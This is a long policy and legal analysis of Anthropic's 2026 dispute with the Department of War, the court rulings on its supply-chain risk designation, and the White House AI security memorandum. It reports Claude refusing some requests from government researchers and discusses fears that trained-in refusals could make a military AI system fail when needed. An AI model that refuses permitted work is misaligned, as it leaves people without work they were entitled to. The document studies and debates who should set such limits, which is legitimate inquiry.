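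Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He argued that AI makes surveillance possible in ways that existing law "was not written to address". For example, a law may let officials obtain several kinds of record separately because nobody expected that one system could combine them into a profile of every citizen. He defended the restriction on weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better technology would remove this objection but strengthen the one about surveillance.

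Michael later gave two episodes as reasons for distrusting Anthropic. In the first, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. In the second, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another of the department's software suppliers. Anthropic put press reports into the court record that identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. The government's record did not show whether the executive's worry was technical, legal or moral, and Michael did not name any step Anthropic took to stop the operation. Amodei told the department that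 the company did not object to it.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers and that none would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets a US department exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

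Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

### The president's order and the two designations

Trump responded about an hour before the deadline on 27 February with a social media post directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Agencies such as the Department of War would have up to six months to phase it out. He said that if the company did not help during that period, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with civil and criminal consequences.

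A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this covered a company that sold boots to the army and used Claude only to answer customers' emails.

Agencies, including many with no military role, acted on the president's post within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs ended or suspended their use of it, and an internal State Department instruction called for canceling everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The president therefore had much more direct control over civilian agencies than over the company.

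On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, supported by a four-page memorandum Michael had written the day before. Congress passed the older statute, section 3252 of title 10, in response to fears that foreign attackers could tamper with military computer systems. The other, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which executive agencies in general can use. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

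Negotiations were still under way on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designations. Michael emailed Amodei that day about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
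| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Judge Lin ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August 2026 | The court let the exclusion stand on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed separate challenges on 9 March because the two statutes send disputes to different courts. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. The department could still stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. In August she made a final ruling for Anthropic on almost every claim.

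Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. The statute also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work. Hegseth's six identical letters to committees did not include that explanation. The government conceded making procedural errors, and that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

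The technical evidence also went against the government. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In her order, Lin accepted the company's undisputed evidence that it could not. Once Anthropic delivers a model, the model does not change, and the company cannot reach it inside the department's systems. Anthropic can alter Claude's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the department tests before deciding whether to install it. The government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build something harmful into a future model.

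Lin found that the government had also violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting on this reasoning without first showing it to the company. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its technology before the government acted.

Lin ruled most firmly on free speech, concluding that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, which the First Amendment forbids. The department had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and nobody in the government called them a security risk until the argument became public. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

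Lin also thought the government was inconsistent in calling Anthropic a threat to national security days after threatening to compel its services as essential. The two positions do conflict if the government is accusing Anthropic of sabotage, since it would hardly force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying its military. They conflict less if the worry is only that Claude may refuse a task, because a refusal could do more harm the more the military depends on Claude.

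Lin ruled against Anthropic on one important claim, that the president's order exceeded his powers and violated the separation of powers. Her decision against the order depends on Anthropic's own constitutional rights and gives Congress no new protection.

### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

The Washington court was less receptive, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges gave more weight to the department's freedom to obtain AI in wartime than to "financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Anthropic was shut out of defence contracts for the time being but could still work for other agencies.

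The D.C. Circuit issued the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The result depended largely on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", it must refer to something hostile. According to Anthropic's later petition to the court, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Katsas instead read it to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

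The court also considered whether Hegseth's judgement of the risk was reasonable, and it resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The most important evidence was that Claude had refused some requests from government researchers and that the parties had disagreed about whether the contract allowed a particular overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage" when needed.

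The first piece of evidence is weak. The refusals occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The more general fear is harder to dismiss. Testing covers only some of the situations a model will encounter, and a model that has learned to refuse one kind of task may also refuse a legitimate task that resembles it. But this risk applies to every model trained to refuse dangerous requests. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot inspect.

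Katsas rejected both constitutional claims. He reasoned that Anthropic had received prompt notice of the exclusion and a chance to contest it, and that wartime urgency excused the lack of a prior hearing. He accepted that the company had engaged in protected speech, but held that Hegseth excluded it for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Kevin Frazier similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Lawfare, 2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary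 for key points when Congress's own words described the threats it meant.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, suggests the reasoning could extend to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service if the government does not pay. Either could count as a risk if a supplier's power to affect its product is enough. The statute also requires, among other things, that less intrusive measures not be reasonably available, but these conditions restrain a secretary only if judges examine his reasons closely.

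The courts disagreed most sharply about motive. Katsas plausibly explains the exclusion itself, since any department that considers a term essential will stop buying from a supplier who rejects it. But this does not explain the actions that only Lin reviewed, because agencies with no military work did not need the disputed term, and neither did contractors who used Claude in their private business. Michael's complaints about the press also suggest that speech had some influence on the department's own decision.

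Under the steel case, executive power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. Katsas treated Hegseth as having that authority, while Henderson thought Congress had never given it for a case like this one. Neither court had to decide whether a president may force a developer to change its model, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Doing so would have been much closer to Truman's seizure of the mills, since the government would have been taking a company's services instead of declining to buy them.

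On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court (*en banc*). It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that applies to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reported for Law360. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month. The exclusion remained in force, although according to Steptoe the department had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion widely to contractors.

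For now, the secretary of war has gained the most within the government. He can exclude a supplier who will not accept his terms, provided he can describe the refusal as a security risk. Congress received letters that lacked the explanation required by law. Hegseth and Michael, the main negotiators, are both civilians, so the case offers little evidence of whether military officers wanted the restrictions removed. Some retired senior officers joined former civilian heads of the armed services in a brief supporting Anthropic.

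### Who replaced Anthropic

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, whose company OpenAI had just replaced, dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information later published, and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. Workers at OpenAI and Google nonetheless filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic.

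By 1 May the department had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If officials followed Hegseth's January memorandum, all eight companies accepted the "any lawful use" term, and any remaining limits come from the law or from how the developers train their models.

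The department found these suppliers in about nine weeks, which supports its claim that it could manage without Anthropic. But rebuilding software that depends on a model takes longer than signing an agreement. Claude had reportedly been used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and both Trump and Hegseth allowed six months for the switch.

The government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for finding and fixing weaknesses in computer systems. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, reportedly began using it. The majority in Washington considered this work limited, but it suggests that the new suppliers had not fully replaced what Anthropic could offer, at least in cybersecurity. The Pentagon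 mostly changed supplier and probably lost some capability for a time, though nobody has published a measurement of the loss.

Other companies could also see what a refusal might cost. Before the injunction, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the government's actions. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. A developer that privately shares Anthropic's concerns now has a strong reason to accept the government's terms without arguing publicly.

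### Should companies or elected officials set the limits?

The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the secretary of war, and Congress funds the armed forces. The public does not elect Anthropic's directors and has no say in whether they tighten or loosen the company's rules. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A general must carry out a lawful policy even if he thinks it mistaken, so it is hard to see why a software supplier should be able to veto it.

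Limits set by suppliers could also be dangerous in practice. Suppose a warship uses an AI system to direct its defences against a hundred incoming drones, far too many for a sailor to approve each shot. If the system treats this as forbidden autonomous killing, it may stop and the crew may die. Even if the contract lets the captain call the supplier for an exception, there would be no time to do so with the drones 40 seconds away. The problem would grow if every supplier had its own rules. A later company might also restrict its product for less admirable reasons, such as protecting its sales in the country the United States was fighting.

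Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gives a measured version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He agrees that national security should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he objects when a supplier sells the military an essential system and then reserves control over lawful uses of it.

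This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but it does not justify ordering unrelated agencies and private companies to avoid Anthropic. "Veto" also exaggerates the company's power in February 2026. Anthropic could withhold its own product, but it could not stop an operation that the military could conduct with another company's, and it had offered to help with the switch to another supplier. The objection would be much stronger if one company had a system far ahead of all others, or if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, because a refusal to sell could then determine what the armed forces were able to do.

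The case for outside limits is that a use of AI in surveillance or autonomous weapons may be lawful only because legislators have not yet considered it. Congress wrote most surveillance law when searching a whole population's records would have taken an enormous staff. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the defense secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

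The department's own lawyers decide first whether a secret use is lawful, and they work for the secretary. The president can remove the inspectors general who might investigate. Members of the congressional intelligence committees may learn of a programme, but they usually cannot discuss it in public. Secrecy can also block lawsuits. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government would intercept their communications. So for a classified system, "any lawful use" can in practice mean any use that the executive's lawyers approve.

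Supporters of outside limits therefore believe a developer's refusal can replace some of the refusals that are lost when AI takes over people's work. If an AI system does the surveillance work of thousands of analysts, its developer is one of the few outsiders whose cooperation the government still needs. Punishing a developer for refusing makes that cooperation easier to obtain.

Anthropic's restrictions would have been a weak check on the Pentagon. The company could not see how the department used Claude Gov, so it relied on the department to respect the contract, just as the public relies on it to respect the law. A written prohibition might still have helped, because officials would have had to break an explicit promise and an employee who objected could have cited it. But it would not have stopped a secretary determined to hide what he was doing.

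Refusals that a developer trains into the model would be stronger, because they work even when no outsider is watching. They are also what the Pentagon fears most, since a model that can refuse an illegal surveillance order may also refuse a legitimate order during a battle. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will refuse only illegal orders.

Congress could settle the question of authority by writing the two restrictions into law, as some members have proposed. Elected legislators would then have set the limits, and "any lawful use" would exclude the uses Anthropic refused. Inspectors and committees would still need access to classified records to check whether the department was obeying the law.

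## The June 2026 security memorandum: government control over fielded systems

On 5 June 2026, while both of Anthropic's lawsuits were still in progress, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It instructs the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other departments with security work to adopt AI faster and to keep control of the systems they buy. The memorandum extended to every supplier much of the position the government had taken in its contract dispute with Anthropic.

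A presidential memorandum gives orders to officials who work for the president. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can cancel it. The June 2026 memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), has seven sections. The second sets policy, and the third contains the instructions for carrying it out.

### Who may stop or change a system

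Section 2(c) requires agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to control what suppliers can do to a fielded system, meaning one that staff already depend on for their missions. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear from the grammar whether government approval would excuse all of these acts or only modification. The White House fact sheet released with the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well. On that reading, a company could still retire an old model if the government agreed.

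The White House has a good reason for this rule. If an army used a company's AI system to send ambulances to wounded soldiers, and the company cut off access during a payment dispute, commanders would lose the system in the middle of an operation. A developer that wants usage restrictions could accept the rule too. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and Judge Lin accepted that the company could not reach Claude once the Pentagon had installed it.

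A contract alone can't satisfy section 2(c), because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even if it has promised not to. Agencies that take the rule literally will want a copy of the weights on their own networks. They could then also delay the developer's updates, including fixes for dangerous faults, until an official approved them.

Section 2(c) restrains companies and adversaries but not officials. It does not name the official who may approve a change, and it does not require anyone to keep a record of changes or notify Congress. If an under secretary told government engineers to remove a model's refusal to profile Americans, section 2(c) would not prevent it. The clause shifts power from the developer to whoever in the department may approve changes.

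### Ending contracts and granting waivers

Under section 3(b), the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This also applies to subcontractors. Officials can end a contract for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The government normally pays for completed work after ending a contract for convenience, but a supplier in default may owe the extra cost of finding a replacement.

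The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes the clause to refer to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The White House probably intended that, but the wording is vaguer. A company that openly proposes a usage restriction, and leaves the agency free to buy elsewhere, has not prevented any use, and one refusal is hardly a pattern. But agency heads decide what counts, and the memorandum does not require them to hold a hearing first, so a developer unsure of what the clause covers will probably ask for fewer or weaker restrictions.

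An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires the agency to keep working with such a company. Possible grounds include testing, urgent operations and sharing intelligence about threats. The National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model might need a waiver. The agency head must personally report any waiver in writing within 30 days to the president's assistants for science and technology and for national security affairs.

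These two advisers have no veto under the text, since they hear about a waiver only after the agency has granted it. But a cabinet secretary who keeps using a company that the president has publicly attacked must now send the White House a signed statement saying so, while nobody has to tell Congress. The waiver system therefore moves some power from the departments to the president's staff, although it also lets a department keep a product it needs.

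In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees it as a response to the government's dependence on systems that it did not design and cannot replicate. In his account, the government uses contracts, the threat of ending them and rival suppliers to get the leverage it would have if it owned the systems. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

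### The stated limits and who could enforce them

Section 2(d) forbids national security agencies from developing or using AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized ...". The surveillance ban adds little to existing law because it covers only unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. It also doesn't address profiles built from lawfully obtained records, a problem Amodei raised with the Pentagon. The censorship ban isn't limited to unlawful acts, so it may prohibit some things that statutes permit. Officials could accuse a supplier of "ideological bias" if they decide that its safety training reflects its politics.

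Four days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, criticised it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC objects to references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The ban on unlawful surveillance is not limited to citizens, and a memorandum can't repeal anyone's statutory rights. The narrower wording could still matter if agencies copy it into their internal rules.

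Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Because the chain consists of individuals, an AI system can pass on an order but has no authority to give one. An officer could cite the definition when refusing an order with an unlawful purpose, since such an order falls outside it. The definition is less helpful when the purpose is lawful but the method isn't. Finding a foreign spy is a lawful objective, for example, but searching every American's email to find him would be unlawful. An officer who refused an order would also face the presumption in military law that orders are lawful.

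In its fact sheet, the White House describes a chain from the American people through the elected president to the soldier. That chain leaves out Congress, which is also elected and shares civilian control of the armed forces.

Section 7(c), a clause presidents routinely include in their directives, states that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an agency wrongly watches someone, that person must therefore discover the surveillance and sue under the Constitution or a statute. The clause also applies to companies, but it would not have defeated Anthropic's successful claims in California, which did not depend on a presidential memorandum.

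| Provision | Who can enforce it inside the executive | What people outside can do |
|---|---|---|
| No company can disable or change a fielded system | Agency heads, through contract terms and terminations | A company can decline to sign, or dispute a termination under contract law |
| Agencies report waivers to the White House | The president and his two advisers | Congress can ask for the reports, but has no right to them under the memorandum |
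| No censorship or unlawful surveillance | Commanders, agency heads and inspectors general | An injured person can sue under other law; Congress can investigate or withhold money |
| Commanders are accountable | Their superiors, up to the president, and military courts | Congress can call witnesses |
| Orders serve a lawful objective | The officers who receive the orders, and government lawyers | A court can rule on the order, usually after someone has carried it out |

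The government can enforce its rights against suppliers by ending a contract, without going to court. Nobody outside the executive has a comparable way to enforce the limits on surveillance. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), a staff summary in the military affairs publication Small Wars Journal, ranks these limits among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any American AI policy, but notes that no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty supports them.

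Officials can also waive limits that exist only as internal policy. In September the Department of Homeland Security, which received Memorandum 11, revised its own AI directive, possibly for unrelated reasons. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer may now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer must document the reasons and cannot override law or government-wide policy. The department kept its rule against relying only on AI for arrests and searches, but the officer can apparently waive that too.

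On 20 November Trump issued an executive order on federal contractors that made it harder for Congress to learn about misuse from the companies that supply the systems. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must "immediately" tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and must withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. If a committee asks a supplier how the Pentagon changed a model, the supplier will therefore have to tell the White House about the request.

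The public cannot read all of the memorandum's policy either. Under section 3(d), a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due within 90 days. It could add safeguards or create exceptions to the published ones, and outsiders cannot tell which. Nguyen thinks the Anthropic dispute did not settle whether the developer, the executive's lawyers, the courts or Congress should decide what counts as lawful. He wants Congress to decide, and to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute.

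### What "steerable" and "controllable" ask of a model

Section 2(c) of the White House memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". The simplest way to steer a model is to give it a standing instruction before each request, but a model trained to refuse certain tasks may still refuse them. Engineers who hold the weights can train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, which can remove a refusal altogether. They can also adjust the numbers that pass between the model's layers while it runs.

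Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". This depends mostly on safeguards around the model, such as logs, alarms, limits on which other programs it can use and a way to shut it down. The Pentagon may not have all of these. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. By February the office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to describe the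 whole department, and some were at an early stage.

Nguyen takes "steerable" to mean steerable to the commander's intent. That is a natural reading in an army, but the definition does not mention a commander, specify whose objectives count, or require those objectives to be lawful.

Suppose an official tells an AI system to search the messages of opposition senators' staff for embarrassing material, calling this counter-intelligence, and the system refuses. The refusal has support in section 2(c), which requires systems to operate in accordance with applicable law, and in section 5(d), which calls for research on steerability that serves mission requirements, "including constitutional protections". But the system is not pursuing the official's objective, and the memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure", so a refusal could look like a failure. If the developer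 trained the model to refuse, officials could also argue that a company had kept the capability to prevent the system's use.

The memorandum does not settle whether a model's trained refusals comply with it. The most sensible reading is that a refusal complies if the government knowingly approved it when accepting the model, because the agency has then chosen the safeguard itself. But the agency could later withdraw its approval and train the refusal out, perhaps just before giving the order that the refusal was meant to stop. If a developer trains in refusals without approval, a secretary may, since the D.C. Circuit's ruling in September, treat that training as a supply-chain risk.

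Designing AI to obey the law is also difficult because the system must determine what the law allows in a particular case before it can properly refuse. The system in this example cannot check whether a judge has issued a warrant, and an official could falsely claim that one exists. It might therefore refuse to help with a proper investigation or assist an improper one. Engineers could instead make it pause until a second official confirms the request, or send a record to the inspector general. Either method would keep the system steerable and controllable while giving another person the chance to object. The memorandum permits such designs but does not require them.

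### What changed from the October 2024 memorandum

Memorandum 11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. An accompanying framework from Biden's officials banned some uses of AI, listed "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to EPIC. One ban was on removing humans from the steps by which a president decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons.

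Trump rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance in one sentence. This did not authorise any of the uses it had banned, because statutes and other policies still apply. But employees lost a written list of these uses to check orders against before deciding whether to object. According to Small Wars Journal, the new memorandum kept the language about human accountability and civil liberties but dropped several layers of review before deployment.

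Biden and Trump also arranged testing differently. Nguyen explains that under Biden, frontier models went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, for voluntary tests. Under Trump's memorandum, the security agencies develop their own tests and make assurance a condition of the contract. Suppliers cannot easily avoid these tests, and the testers can use classified scenarios. But the testers may work for the same secretary who wants to use the system quickly.

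The White House argues that Biden's memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. EPIC says the new memorandum removes safeguards and gives only lip service to constitutional rights. Its complaint that nothing replaced the old framework may have been premature, since section 3(c) gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy with reporting requirements. Horowitz finds more continuity than change. He agrees with both administrations that humans must be responsible for military AI, and mainly doubts whether people will trust this White House to apply the policy. He thinks the same words would have been more credible from an earlier administration. Biden's framework was also executive policy, so it too could restrain officials only for as long as the president wanted it to.

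### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

Section 3(a) required the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and review it every year. The department first issued the directive in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

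The directive does not ban any particular weapon. Horowitz, who then led the Pentagon's emerging capabilities office, told reporters this when the department released the 2023 version (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to the Department of Defense, some autonomous weapons need an additional review by senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains why the standard is hard to apply. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects its own targets, a semi-autonomous one can attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "Appropriate" human judgment has no formal definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. An operator therefore doesn't have to control a weapon constantly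 or approve each shot.

In the article's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may be attacking the group the operator chose, or they may be choosing new targets themselves. The directive does not settle which, so it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible for a mistake.

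The revision was due on 3 September. It had not appeared by late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Apparently it had still not appeared by early December. The new version's requirements for human judgment are therefore unknown, and the 2023 standard remains the public one.

Other decisions suggest that the Pentagon wants more freedom to use autonomous weapons. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a chapter on future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require "completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg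 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two accounts are compatible if the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. IANS reports that the United States and Russia forced negotiators at the United Nations to drop a proposed requirement that humans review targets selected by AI.

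Some officers are more cautious in public. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, thinks AI may one day determine which targets to hit. He told a conference that people must first be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Under the memorandum, the secretary writes the standard that commanders like him must meet, and the commanders are accountable for the results.

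On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for these weapons, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. The new command needs authority from Congress, but the two officials in charge of the project wrote on 30 November that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could therefore give the command some of its powers, and rewrite the rules on human judgment that it will follow, before Congress votes on either.

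## The White House and the AI companies: review, shareholding and the Super Intelligence Force

Memorandum 11 governs companies that sell AI to the security agencies. On 2 June 2026, three days before he signed it, President Trump signed an executive order about unreleased AI models. Congress had not given him the power to approve such releases, so the order relied on the developers' consent. By November he had also obtained a public pledge from six technology companies and set up a task force to deal with them. His commerce secretary had also used an export law against one of them.

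### Voluntary review before release

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mainly addresses the danger that a model could help people break into computer systems. The National Security Agency runs a classified test of models' hacking ability, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

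An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review. Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former chief AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry worries that voluntary review would become licensing and help China catch up.

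Ninety days is a long delay for a company whose rivals may each release a new model in that time. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubt that the government's civilian testing centre could review every model it might receive, although they think review is worth the drawbacks. The law firm Jones Walker takes the cut to 30 days as a sign that officials never thought the longer period did much for safety. That is possible, but officials may instead have given up useful testing time to get the companies to take part. Jones Walker is right that the reviewers cannot stop a release, whatever they find.

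Developers can decline to share a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order attaches no penalty to the "covered" label, and the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model that its developer withheld. The choice of trusted partners, who get early access to models, may matter more. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long early access can last, so officials and a developer could let one bank use a new model to find faults in its software while a competing bank waits. Officials therefore have a valuable favour to offer, and a developer that takes part helps decide who receives it.

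CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in early August that an official had confirmed the detailed framework was finished. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that discussed it in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test could show hackers which capabilities to look for. But unless outsiders can see the general rules, they cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike.

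### The export-control letter to Anthropic

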